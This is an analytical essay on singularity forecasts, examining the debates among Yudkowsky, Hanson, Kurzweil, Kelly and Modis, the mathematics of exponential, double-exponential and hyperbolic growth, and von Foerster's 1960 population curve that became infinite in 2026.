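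The difficulty appears before the curve reaches infinity. For the twentieth doubling, the designers have two minutes to design, manufacture and switch on the next generation of computers. By then they think about half a million times faster than people, but that doesn't make their factories run half a million times faster.

The series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each one takes twice as much work as the one before. The designers are also twice as fast each time, so every doubling still takes two calendar years, and we get the exponential growth we started with.

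Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that twice as much thinking would halve the doubling time. He wasn't sure whose thinking counted, so he tried two versions. If all of humanity's counted, the record did not fit, because the human population had grown for a very long time while computer hardware did not improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in doubling times. If only the people working on computer hardware counted, their numbers had grown over the previous half-century, but doubling times had not shortened in proportion. Hanson asked whether anybody had figures. He also did not think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

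These objections are based on increasing the number of people, while Yudkowsky's example made the same researchers faster. A thousand extra engineers may duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, which is less of a problem for one engineer who thinks a thousand times faster. Hanson's evidence therefore does not refute the series, but it does show that extra thinking had not sped up progress in the way a simple reading would suggest. Yudkowsky offered no evidence that faster thinking would do so.

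Damien Sullivan disputed a different premise, Yudkowsky's description of the existing rate of improvement as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate new chips, so each generation of chips was helping people design the next, yet this feedback had produced only exponential growth. He expected computers to take over still more of the work, but asked, "would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential? I don't see why."

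Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that he had meant the passage as an illustration of explosive growth and positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said the scenario was not even plausible as it stood, because nobody could justify assuming that an eighteen-month doubling time would continue for ever or that AI systems would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. It also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He called it a least-case argument. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and that this positive feedback speeds progress up enormously.

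This is a fair defence of an illustration, but it doesn't support the speed. Yudkowsky then made stronger claims than those in the series. Given computing power equal to the brain's and a project the size of the one that built the atomic bomb, he thought he could have an intelligence with superhuman technological and scientific abilities running within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. His reason was "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Hanson had no way to check Yudkowsky's confidence in himself, though he could at least check the curve against history.

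### Doubts about what people choose to plot

Alexander Chislenko, one of Hanson's thirteen commentators, was suspicious of how people choose their curves. Forecasters had first plotted world population, which followed a hyperbola until its growth slowed. They moved on to energy consumption, whose growth also slowed, then to expansion into space, and finally to computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to lead up to an explosion in that one quantity. Chislenko thought people naturally pay most attention to quantities that are about to peak, because those are the hottest trends of the day. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

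His point follows from the shape of an S-curve, which on an ordinary plot is steepest halfway to its ceiling. Anyone looking for the most dramatic graph will therefore tend to pick quantities that are near that midpoint and can double only once more. Stine did something like this with speed in 1961.

But the pattern doesn't show when a particular curve will flatten, or even whether it is about to. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a recent essay on forecasts of this kind, recalls that year after year official forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, while it kept growing at the same rate. Chislenko gives a reason to distrust a curve picked for its steepness, but predicting when it will flatten requires knowing something about what drives it.

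Michael Lorrey, who had compared the singularity to a receding horizon, drew his own chart for the list on 16 September 1998. The horizontal axis shows time measured from the observer's present, and the vertical axis shows advancement. The observer is always at zero and counts as "human", with "animal" behind and "superhuman" ahead. A curve climbs towards a vertical wall marked "singularity". As observers advance, they see further up the curve and the whole scale moves with them, so the wall is always ahead.

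Lorrey's chart works for exponential growth. If we slide along an exponential curve and rescale the vertical axis to match, we get exactly the same picture, so every generation can see itself as standing at the foot of a wall. The chart does not work for hyperbolic growth, where the curve goes to infinity at a fixed date, which is the same for every observer. Lorrey drew the wall of a hyperbolic curve but made it recede as the apparent wall of an exponential curve does.

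Another contributor, Emlyn O'Regan (2001), replied in October to someone who had cited Kurzweil. He wrote in *RE: Singularity Blindness* that "a scenario involving only exponential improvement is one which does not have a singularity". He thought exponential growth brings major upheavals at a steady rate, which society had already become quite good at coping with. If doubling times kept shrinking, society could not adapt in the same way, because the upheavals would come faster and faster. He attributed the idea of shrinking doubling times to others and did not endorse it.

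O'Regan also found a weakness in the early part of the speed-of-transport curve. He wrote that everybody walked for a very long time and then somebody rode a horse, which is one big jump rather than a curve. It looks like smooth acceleration only because somebody later drew a line through it.

### How the graphs became the definition

By the end of the 1990s many people took the graphs to be the argument itself. In December 1999 a columnist in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, defined the singularity in terms of ever faster change, graphs of computing power that shoot up towards infinity, and a collapse in people's ability to predict the future. Yudkowsky sent a letter of correction, which the magazine printed in March 2000. When the question came up again, he reposted the letter on 30 July 2001 in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky 2001), where he gave the following history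 of the confusion.

The word "singularity" passed from mathematics to the physics of black holes. Vinge borrowed it from physics to describe a point where models break down, without the idea that some quantity becomes infinite. In the passage Yudkowsky quoted, Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

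Other people then tried to predict when this would happen. The most famous attempt extended Moore's law until it reached an estimate of the brain's processing power, and arrived at 2035. By 2000, Yudkowsky considered both the trend and the estimate out of date. Others projected when engineers would work at the level of single atoms, or when human lifespan would begin to rise by more than a year every year.

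A separate group asked what would come after the singularity. If intelligent machines are better at improving intelligence, perhaps the improvement goes to infinity. Yudkowsky said he was among those who had "half-seriously" suggested this, and repeated his series of two years, one year, six months and three months.

In his account the two ideas then "sort of heterodyned", a radio term for mixing two signals to produce a third. The graphs of the future from the first idea combined with the infinity from the second to produce a graph of the future that goes to infinity "on any grounds whatsoever". His example was world population, which fits a hyperbola much better than an exponential and, in the version he used, becomes infinite in 2029. This has nothing to do with improving intelligence, but people easily mistook it for Vinge's idea because it is a projection with a mathematical singularity,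 infinity and a discontinuity. The word had returned to its mathematical meaning. Yudkowsky insisted that it really meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of our predictions.

This account explains very well how one word came to cover unrelated graphs, but it is less reliable about who came first. Although Yudkowsky credited Vinge with the first use of the term about the future, Ulam had used it in print in 1958, in a sentence about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam's usage is closer to the columnist's definition than to Yudkowsky's. Stine published his graphs that went to infinity in 1961, before Vinge's readers could have mixed the two ideas, so Vinge's success gave a name to graphs that already existed.

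Vinge, and not only "others," calculated dates, using the hardware curve in 1993 to arrive at 2005 to 2030. Even the passage Yudkowsky quoted begins with a curve of sorts, since Vinge says he had "tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself falling into an abyss. Yudkowsky's own definition had also changed. In his 1998 comment for Hanson's discussion, he had defined the singularity by runaway positive feedback, which is much closer to the infinite series than to a failure of prediction.

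### Three uses of a graph

Whether the graphs misstate the argument depends on how each author used them. An author can use a graph to argue that a break is coming, to illustrate how one might work, or to estimate when it will happen. An author who uses it as evidence needs some reason to think the trend will continue beyond the data. One who uses it as an illustration only needs to state the assumptions clearly. One who uses it to date the break needs a reliable trend and a threshold for the trend to cross.

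| Author | As evidence | As illustration | To set a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinlein | For ever steeper progress, with no particular break | – | At least eight times as much change by 2000 |
| Stine | For an unknown breakthrough | How new devices take over from old ones | Near-infinite speed by 1982 |
| Broderick | For general acceleration, after rejecting Stine's curves | How a swell becomes a spike on a long chart | – |
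| Lorrey | – | How the horizon recedes | – |
| Yudkowsky | Disclaimed in 1998 | How feedback shortens each doubling | Brain-level computers around 2035 |
| Vinge | – | – | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |

Yudkowsky's complaint holds for the first column. Heinlein and Stine did use their curves as evidence, but for a different claim. Neither argued that superhuman minds would make the future hard to understand, so the failure of Stine's forecasts does not count against Vinge. The speed and population curves, right or wrong, are not evidence for or against the claim about intelligence.

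The critics have a good answer to the last column, which is that if the curve was never part of the argument, neither was the date. Yudkowsky's series shows this, because it starts on the day that machines match the brain and doesn't specify when that day will come. He got 2035 by extending Moore's law to an estimate of the brain's power. Another version of the passage, which Papworth copied onto her blog in *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*, uses the same method and gives 2021, but the mechanism is the same with either starting date.

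Defenders of the singularity have found it hard to argue without the curve. In *Singularity Objections*, a compilation of replies to common objections, Thomas McCabe (2008) addressed the objection that extending graphs proves nothing about AI. He answered that the case did not depend on Kurzweil's predictions, and pointed instead to growing processing power, better brain scanning, and estimates that machines as powerful as the brain would be cheap and common "within a few decades". This argument still extends a hardware trend to a threshold, as Vinge had done in 1993. Elsewhere McCabe wrote that the singularity would be a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands of years. That reply does not rely on the curve, but it gives up any claim that the singularity is near.

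On 7 September 1998 Finney suggested that computers would overtake the combined brainpower of humanity within a few decades, and that the world's ability to solve problems might then grow as fast as its computing power. In the posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and reasoned that if total computer power kept growing at its present rate even after it dominated the economy, the economy might double every two years. That would be a spectacular change in growth rate, but Hanson doubted it was fast enough for Vinge, who had written of a transformation within days or months. To get from two years to days, the feedback would have to make each round of improvement shorter than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that for growth to become infinite, the time per round must fall rapidly towards zero. Yudkowsky's series assumes this,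 but he said it was only an illustration.

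## What an exponential curve can and cannot show

Ray Kurzweil thought that doubling times in computing had been shrinking long before any machine could take over the research. For *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 calculators and computers built over the twentieth century. Even on a log plot, his points curved upwards. Calculations per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

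### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil called the general pattern the law of accelerating returns, and applied it to biological evolution as well as technology. He argued that progress speeds up further progress, because people use each generation of tools to make the next. He also argued that people spend more on developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself. His example in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) was the computer industry, which grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars a year in revenue.

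Kurzweil did not expect any single technology to sustain this growth. He thought each basic method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve until it levels off, and then a new one replaces it. By his count this had happened four times in computing, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them. Stine had made much the same argument about vehicles, but Kurzweil had a better reason to expect a successor, because engineers use computers to design the next computers, whereas a faster horse doesn't help anyone build a train.

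His mathematical model has three quantities: computing power per dollar, knowledge of how to build computers, and spending on computation. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to the total amount of computing, which is power times spending. If spending is constant, knowledge grows by a constant percentage, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending grows exponentially, the percentage does too, and the result is a "double exponential", an exponential whose exponent is itself growing exponentially. (The general formula that Kurzweil printed for this is a slip. It has the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which is just b^(cdt²), so its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year. The formula he fitted to the data is a true double exponential.)

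The fitted formula gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). These are some of its values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2050 | 4 × 10^26 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 10^58 | 4 months |
| 2200 | 10^225 | 5 weeks |

The formula gives a finite value for every year, including the one in the last row. That value is absurd as a forecast, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The formula's doubling time halves about every 57 years, so it never reaches zero. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time halves with every doubling, which produces a singularity in finite time.

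Kurzweil wrote that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates remain finite. By the singularity he meant the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth, when technology's expansion appears infinitely fast to people who have not enhanced their own minds. His singularity is a change in growth rate together with a limit to what some people can follow.

The rise in the growth rate depends on spending, which cannot outgrow the economy forever. Once spending stops rising, Kurzweil's equations give an ordinary exponential. There is some evidence that the growth rate of the world's total computing capacity rose for a while. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, cites a 2011 estimate that capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years, and 130-fold over the seven after that. The doubling time fell from about 16 months to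 12. But total capacity also grows when people buy more machines, so these figures can't show that the growth rate of computing per dollar was rising.

Since then computing per dollar has kept growing very fast, but the growth seems to have stopped accelerating. Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second around 2023, assuming the low-precision kind that neural networks use. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,000 in 2001 dollars, can do about 7 × 10^14 of these a second, roughly 30 times fewer than he forecast. One product is a rough gauge, but measured from his figure for 2000, it implies a doubling time of about 15 months, while his formula required an average close to 12.

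Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. He based this on an assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade, not on the computing data. Counting the first decade at twice the initial rate, the second at four times, and so on gives 20,460 years, while a smoothly rising rate gives closer to 15,000. A bigger problem than this difference is that a "year of progress" has no unit, so nobody can check the total as they could check a chart of calculations per dollar. Heinlein's curve of human achievement has the same problem.

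### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. He marked the knee on a graph. But an exponential curve has no such point, and the proof takes two lines. Let a quantity double every d years, and look at it T years later:

2^((t + T)/d) = 2^(T/d) × 2^(t/d)

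The first factor on the right is constant, so moving T years along the curve only multiplies its height, and rescaling the vertical axis undoes that.

The knee of an exponential curve, where it seems to turn sharply upward, depends on the scale of the graph. A curve with a knee in 2005 would have one in 1905 if it were redrawn on a different scale. Suppose we put the knee where the curve reaches a tenth of the graph's height. The knee will then always come 3.3 doubling times before the curve leaves the top, whether the top is a thousand or a trillion, so choosing the top also sets the date of the knee. A double exponential does little to establish a real knee, because on a log plot it has the shape of an ordinary exponential, and the same argument applies there.

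Kurzweil's own parable shows that he needed a threshold from outside the curve. A man owns a lake where the lily pads double every few days. He goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered all of it and killed his fish. The danger is real, but its date depends on the size of the lake, so nobody could find it by studying the curve of lily pads alone. The size of the lake also determines when the doubling has to stop.

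### The Countdown to Singularity chart

Kurzweil also had a chart, "Countdown to Singularity", that seemed to point to a date. It plots events in biological evolution and human technology together. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points run from the origin of life, two billion years before cells, to the personal computer, 14 years before the World Wide Web, and they lie close to a straight line.

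If a chart plots the gap to the next event, g, against the time before the present, T, on log-log axes, a straight line with a slope of 1 means that log g = log T + log k, or g = kT, for some constant k. Each gap is then a fixed fraction of the time left until the present. If k is a half, an event 8,000 years ago is followed by one 4,000 years ago, then by others 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. Infinitely many events fit in before T reaches zero. The number of events per year is about 1/(kT), a hyperbola that becomes infinite at T = 0, which is whatever date the person drawing the chart has chosen to call the present.

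We can test how much that choice matters with a list of 28 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis compiled and Kurzweil also plotted. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives their dates in years before 2000. The table uses the same events and changes only the year from which we count back.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as share of time left until 1900 | Until 2000 | Until 2100 |
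|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion | 1.9 billion | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% | 43% | 42% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| Renaissance | 539 | 316 | 72% | 59% | 49% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Modern physics | 100 | 50 | – | 50% | 25% |

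Twenty of the 28 milestones are more than 10,000 years old. On a chart 25 centimetres wide, moving the zero by a century would shift the youngest of those twenty by about a tenth of a millimetre, and the others by less. The billions of years of data that make the chart so impressive therefore cannot show whether the infinite point belongs in 1900, 2000 or 2100. Only the last few events can distinguish between those dates, and their importance is the hardest to judge.

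The line also can't be right all the way to its end, because with the zero at 2000, it puts infinitely many milestones before that year. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, came from computing. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, he expected the machines built each year in the mid-2040s to have a billion times the combined computing capacity of all human brains. A billion is a round number, and a threshold of a million or a trillion would have put the date in a different decade.

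### Who chooses the events

Kurzweil expected people to object that he had picked the events himself. He answered with fifteen lists by other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Together, the lists showed the same trend, but with a thicker line.

Modis, who had collected the fifteen lists, admitted that only twelve were independent. One had reached him without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates.

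Combining lists of milestones cancels out individual errors, such as one author dating the first cities a little early, but it would not remove a bias that every author shared, even if all fifteen lists were independent. If everyone remembers recent events better, the combined list will also favor recent events. Modis raised this problem himself after someone told him he should have included Facebook as a milestone because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was, and he thought our habit of forgetting older events could by itself explain the whole pattern.

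Modis's milestones average about three for every power of ten in years before the present. For example, there are three between ten million and a hundred million years ago, and three between a thousand and ten thousand. An author who wanted to give each of these periods similar space would produce a straight line whatever had happened. The axes also make the points look closer to a straight line. No gap between milestones can be longer than the time from the earlier one to the present, and Modis's gaps range from 35% to 90% of that time. That is a lot of variation, but it takes up less than half of one power of ten on a chart that spans ten.

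Some of the acceleration is surely real. People made similar stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and forgetting cannot explain the whole difference between that period and a century of modern engineering. But the chart cannot show how much of the acceleration is real and how much appears because its makers remembered recent events better than older ones.

### Kelly's phantom and Kurzweil's reply

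Kevin Drum (2005), a blogger for the *Washington Monthly*, noticed that the Countdown chart stopped about thirty years short of the present. He extended the line and concluded that the singularity should be "right on our doorstep" rather than 40 years away.

The writer Kevin Kelly built on Drum's extension in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on his blog The Technium. He argued that the singularity is an illusion that appears whenever someone looks back along an exponential curve. The same chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. Philip Winston illustrated the problem with graphs of a curve that looks vertical at its right-hand edge. If you extend the curve by ten years and rescale the graph, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve looks vertical at the new edge.

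Kelly is right about exponentials, for the reason given above for the knee, and right that the Countdown chart puts its infinite point at the present by construction. But he mistakenly treats these as the same fact. He wrote that exponential growth becomes a perfectly straight line on a log-log graph, but it does so on a log plot, where only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Suppose the gap between events halved every ten years, as in steady exponential acceleration. The gap would shrink enormously between a thousand years ago and a hundred, but hardly at all between one year ago and one month ago. On Kurzweil's log-log axes, the points would therefore level off near the present instead of following a straight line down.

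His claim that "ANY log-log graph" shows a singularity at the present is also too strong, because a quantity that never changes gives a flat line on one. Winston's demonstration works for an exponential, which has no special date, but it fails for a hyperbola with a fixed pole, as Lorrey's receding wall did in 1998.

If Franklin had used only those of Modis's milestones that were already past in 1800, his chart would have had a gap of 316 years between the Renaissance and the industrial revolution. That is 93% of the 339 years from the Renaissance to 1800, far above the usual half. To get a good straight line, he would have had to fill the gap with events that seemed important in 1800 but have since dropped off the lists. He probably would have done so, but Kelly's best example then depends on how people remember history, which his mathematics doesn't cover.

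Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, rejected Drum's extension as "utterly invalid". He wrote, as he had already told Drum by e-mail, that a straight line can be extended only when time is on an ordinary scale and the quantity is on a logarithmic one, and only after checking that new technologies are available to keep the trend going. He said the log-log charts were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated. This rule is sensible, but it means that the chart called "Countdown to Singularity" cannot be extended to predict a singularity.

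He also said that infinity was irrelevant. His metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see beyond, though we can still reason about what lies there. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same at every point, but said its consequences vary. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, which looked identical on a log plot but changed how people lived.

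This is a good answer to Kelly. A smooth curve can cross a threshold that matters a great deal, as the lily pads do, but the threshold has to come from something other than the curve. For the internet, it came from the number of people in the world, which also limits growth. If a technology changes society by reaching a large share of the population, its number of users can't double many more times after that.

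When Kelly reposted the essay, a reader objected that a system can reorganise abruptly even while the quantity driving it changes smoothly. Water, for example, freezes at a particular temperature however gradually it cools. Kelly agreed. He admitted that he had confused such a phase transition with an intelligence explosion, and thought a phase transition could come "any day now". His argument against the graph was therefore not an argument against a break in history.

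### Modis and the S-curve

Modis thought the growth would end well before a singularity. He was one of the journal editors who reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, and he found that Kurzweil had used his milestones as evidence for a conclusion he rejected. Modis believed that all natural growth is logistic, because its rate is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come.

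Modis tried to work out how much growth remains when a trend begins to look explosive. When a logistic curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is too high by p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the error is 15%, which Modis considered large enough for anyone to notice. He also argued that growth below about 10% of its final size can't seriously affect society, comparing it to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. So by the time people are talking about a knee in the curve, the ceiling should be roughly 7 to 14 times the present level, which is a big increase but far below Kurzweil's trillions.

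His examples were US oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a microprocessor. Cumulative oil production closely fitted an exponential curve from 1859 to 1951, then fell below it. He placed the knee of the curve in the early 1930s, when cumulative production was at 7% of its eventual ceiling and cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport.

The transistor example is circular. Modis assumed that the trend would level off by the late 2020s and fitted the curve under that constraint, so his finding that the industry had reached about an eighth of its ceiling follows from that assumption.

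The early part of a logistic curve does not show where the curve will level off. If we double the ceiling and move the midpoint later by one doubling time, the early curve stays almost exactly the same. A forecaster who has seen only the exponential part can fit a ceiling of ten times today's level or a million times today's level equally well. This is a problem for anyone predicting a plateau from a chart, including a chart of AI progress.

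Kurzweil accepted that every single technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain this growth in this century. Modis replied that the small S-curves stack up to form a large one, which flattens in its turn. Both claims can be true. Physical limits mean that there must be a final ceiling, but Modis had no way to tell from the small curves how high it was. He thought he could tell, because in his model successive small S-curves last longer until the middle of the large one and then get shorter. He applied this model to versions of Microsoft Windows.

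### What has happened since 2012

Modis deserves credit for making forecasts that can be checked. He fitted an S-curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when others were predicting catastrophe. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and the data to 1998 agreed with it. His forecasts from 2012 have done much worse.

| Trend | Modis's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per microprocessor | Less than 8 times more, levelling off by the late 2020s | 3.1 billion on Intel's Poulson (2012), 92 billion on Apple's M3 Max (2023), about 30 times more |
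| Internet users | Ceilings of 72% in the US, about 67% in the EU and 33% elsewhere | About 90% or more in the US and EU; about two-thirds of the whole world by 2024 |
| US economic output | Slowing growth from 2013 onwards | Mostly 2% to 3% a year apart from the pandemic, with no steady slowdown |
| Windows | Shorter and shorter intervals between versions after Windows XP | More than six years between Windows 10 and 11, longer than XP's five |

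The chips are not strictly comparable, since Apple's includes a large graphics processor, but the transistor count doubled about every 27 months from one to the other, close to the old trend. Modis expected US economic output to pass the middle of its S-curve and then grow by fewer dollars each year. Steady growth of 2% to 3% instead adds more dollars each year as the economy gets larger. He was right that growth had slowed from its twentieth-century average, a change that a single exponential fitted to the whole period would miss.

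The most instructive case is American oil production, for which Modis's S-curve has its midpoint in the early 1970s. Annual production should have declined permanently after that. It did decline for decades, but then companies learned to extract oil from shale, and from 2018 production set new records. Smartphones similarly expanded internet use by bringing people online who had never owned a computer. In both cases a new technology started a new S-curve, as Kurzweil would expect, and Modis's method did not predict it.

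None of this supports a singularity, because exponential growth remains finite at any date. Modis's own milestones produced an even worse forecast in his other fit, which he called exponential. He measured the change each milestone brought as one divided by the gap to the next, and found that it grew by a constant factor per milestone. But if the change doubles with each milestone, the gap halves, so change follows a hyperbola in calendar time. The fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022, and infinite change within a year after that.

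Modis's logistic fit to the same data put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after it in 2078. It fitted only slightly better, and he called the difference a weak argument. It also implied that the rate of change in the history of the universe had peaked in the mid-1990s, so that people born in the 1940s would see more change than anyone before or after them. Placing that peak in Modis's own adult life deserves the same suspicion as placing the singularity in his lifetime, because he drew both curves from a list of events measured back from 2000.

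The forecast for 2033 is still open. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the next milestone. Many people would now choose the generative AI of the 2020s, which would mean his curve placed the milestone about a decade too late. But his method has no test for whether generative AI ranks with the transistor or with Facebook.

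## Population growth and the curve that predicted infinity in 2026

World population can be counted, at least roughly, while Modis's milestones depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a milestone. In 1960, three researchers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates. Their curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Yudkowsky wanted to keep this curve separate from Vinge's idea.

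### How one exponent separates the curves

Suppose the number of people added each year depends on how many there are already:

dN/dt = aN^p

Here N is the population, and a and p are constants. If we divide both sides by N, we get the growth rate, aN^(p − 1). When p = 1, the rate is the same at every population size, so growth is exponential. As the population grows, the rate rises if p is above 1 and falls if p is below 1.

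To find out whether N ever becomes infinite, divide the equation by N^p and integrate from a starting population N₀. For any p other than 1, the result is:

N^(1 − p) = N₀^(1 − p) − (p − 1)at

If p is above 1, the left-hand side is 1/N^(p − 1). The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, at which point N must be infinite. This happens after 1/((p − 1)r) years, where r is the initial growth rate. If p is below 1, the left-hand side is a positive power of N that rises by the same amount every year, so N is finite at every date.

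The table shows what happens to a population that starts out growing at 1% a year.

| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years | never |
| 0.5 | 83 years | 117 years | 166 years | never |
| 1 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | never |
| 1.5 | 59 years | 41 years | 29 years | 200 years |
| 2 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | 100 years |

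Any p above 1 produces a finite-time singularity, but if p is only slightly above 1, the singularity is very far in the future. At p = 1.01, this population would take 10,000 years to reach it.

### Why a larger population might grow faster

In most species, crowding slows growth. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which presented the fit, accepted that fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes follow S-curves because they compete for a limited supply of food. But Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two co-authors thought people might be different because they can communicate. They argued that people form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and that a bigger coalition may play better. They called this assumption "not absurd" and let the growth rate rise with a power of the population,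 which makes p greater than 1.

Invention gives a more specific reason. Once somebody has worked out how to rotate crops, everyone can use the method, and a larger population contains more people who might work it out. The physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, turned this into two equations. In a simplified form, let F stand for useful knowledge and related achievements, measured so that F equals the population's growth rate:

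dN/dt = FN

dF/dt = bFN

The second equation means that knowledge grows faster when there are more people to add to it and more knowledge for them to build on. Dividing it by the first gives dF/dN = b, so F = c + bN for some constant c. Putting this back into the first equation gives:

dN/dt = cN + bN²

While the population is small, the first term dominates and growth is close to exponential. When the population is large, the second term dominates and p is effectively 2.

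The value p = 2 depends on how much existing knowledge helps people find more. If it does not help at all, then dF/dt = bN, and the same steps make the growth rate of a large population proportional to the square root of its size. That gives p = 1.5, and the population still reaches infinity in a finite time. Both versions assume that people will always turn better technology into faster population growth, and this was the assumption that failed.

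### The fit of 1960

Von Foerster and his co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copied from one another. They used least squares to find the three constants in their formula:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The stated errors were ±5.5 years for the date, ±0.14 × 10^11 for the numerator, and ±0.009 for the exponent. Population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to p = 2.01, so each doubling took about half as long as the one before.

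The exact day was partly a joke. Berliner Zeitung's *Forscher berechneten 1960 den Weltuntergang* (2026) explains that von Foerster chose a Friday the 13th that was also his birthday. The central estimate does fall 87% of the way through 2026, on 13 or 14 November, but its eleven-year error range is too wide to single out a day.

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed, more seriously, that the date had barely moved over the centuries. They said Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. If so, the curve had a fixed date, which Kelly's exponentials lack.

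Readers could not tell how seriously to take the prediction. *Science* printed letters that called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts, and the authors vigorously defended their mathematics. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in von Foerster's papers that the original wording had people "choke" to death rather than "be squeezed". Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke.

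### When the population left the curve

The formula can be checked against rounded population figures, taking its value at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula, billions | Recorded, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For thirty years this was a very good forecast. Berliner Zeitung reports that in the 1970s and 1980s it did better than many expert projections, and the political scientist Roger Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, calls its record over the first three decades impressive. After that the formula fails, even if the date is moved to the late end of its error range. With the infinity in mid-2032 and the other constants unchanged, it would still give almost 15 billion people for 2020.

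SciTechDaily says the population departed from the curve around 1993, while *End of the world in 2026?*, a post with an interactive version of the model, puts the departure around 2000. Both dates are reasonable, because the recorded population crossed below the curve in about 1993 or 1994, but the gap took a few more years to become obvious on a graph.

The growth process had changed much earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen dates the peak in the population growth rate to the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The peak was a little over 2% a year. The formula required only 1.5% in 1960, so the population at first rose above the predicted level. But the formula's rate kept rising, to 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990, while the real rate fell. The real rate dropped below the formula's in about the mid-1970s,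 and the population took almost another twenty years to fall back to the predicted level.

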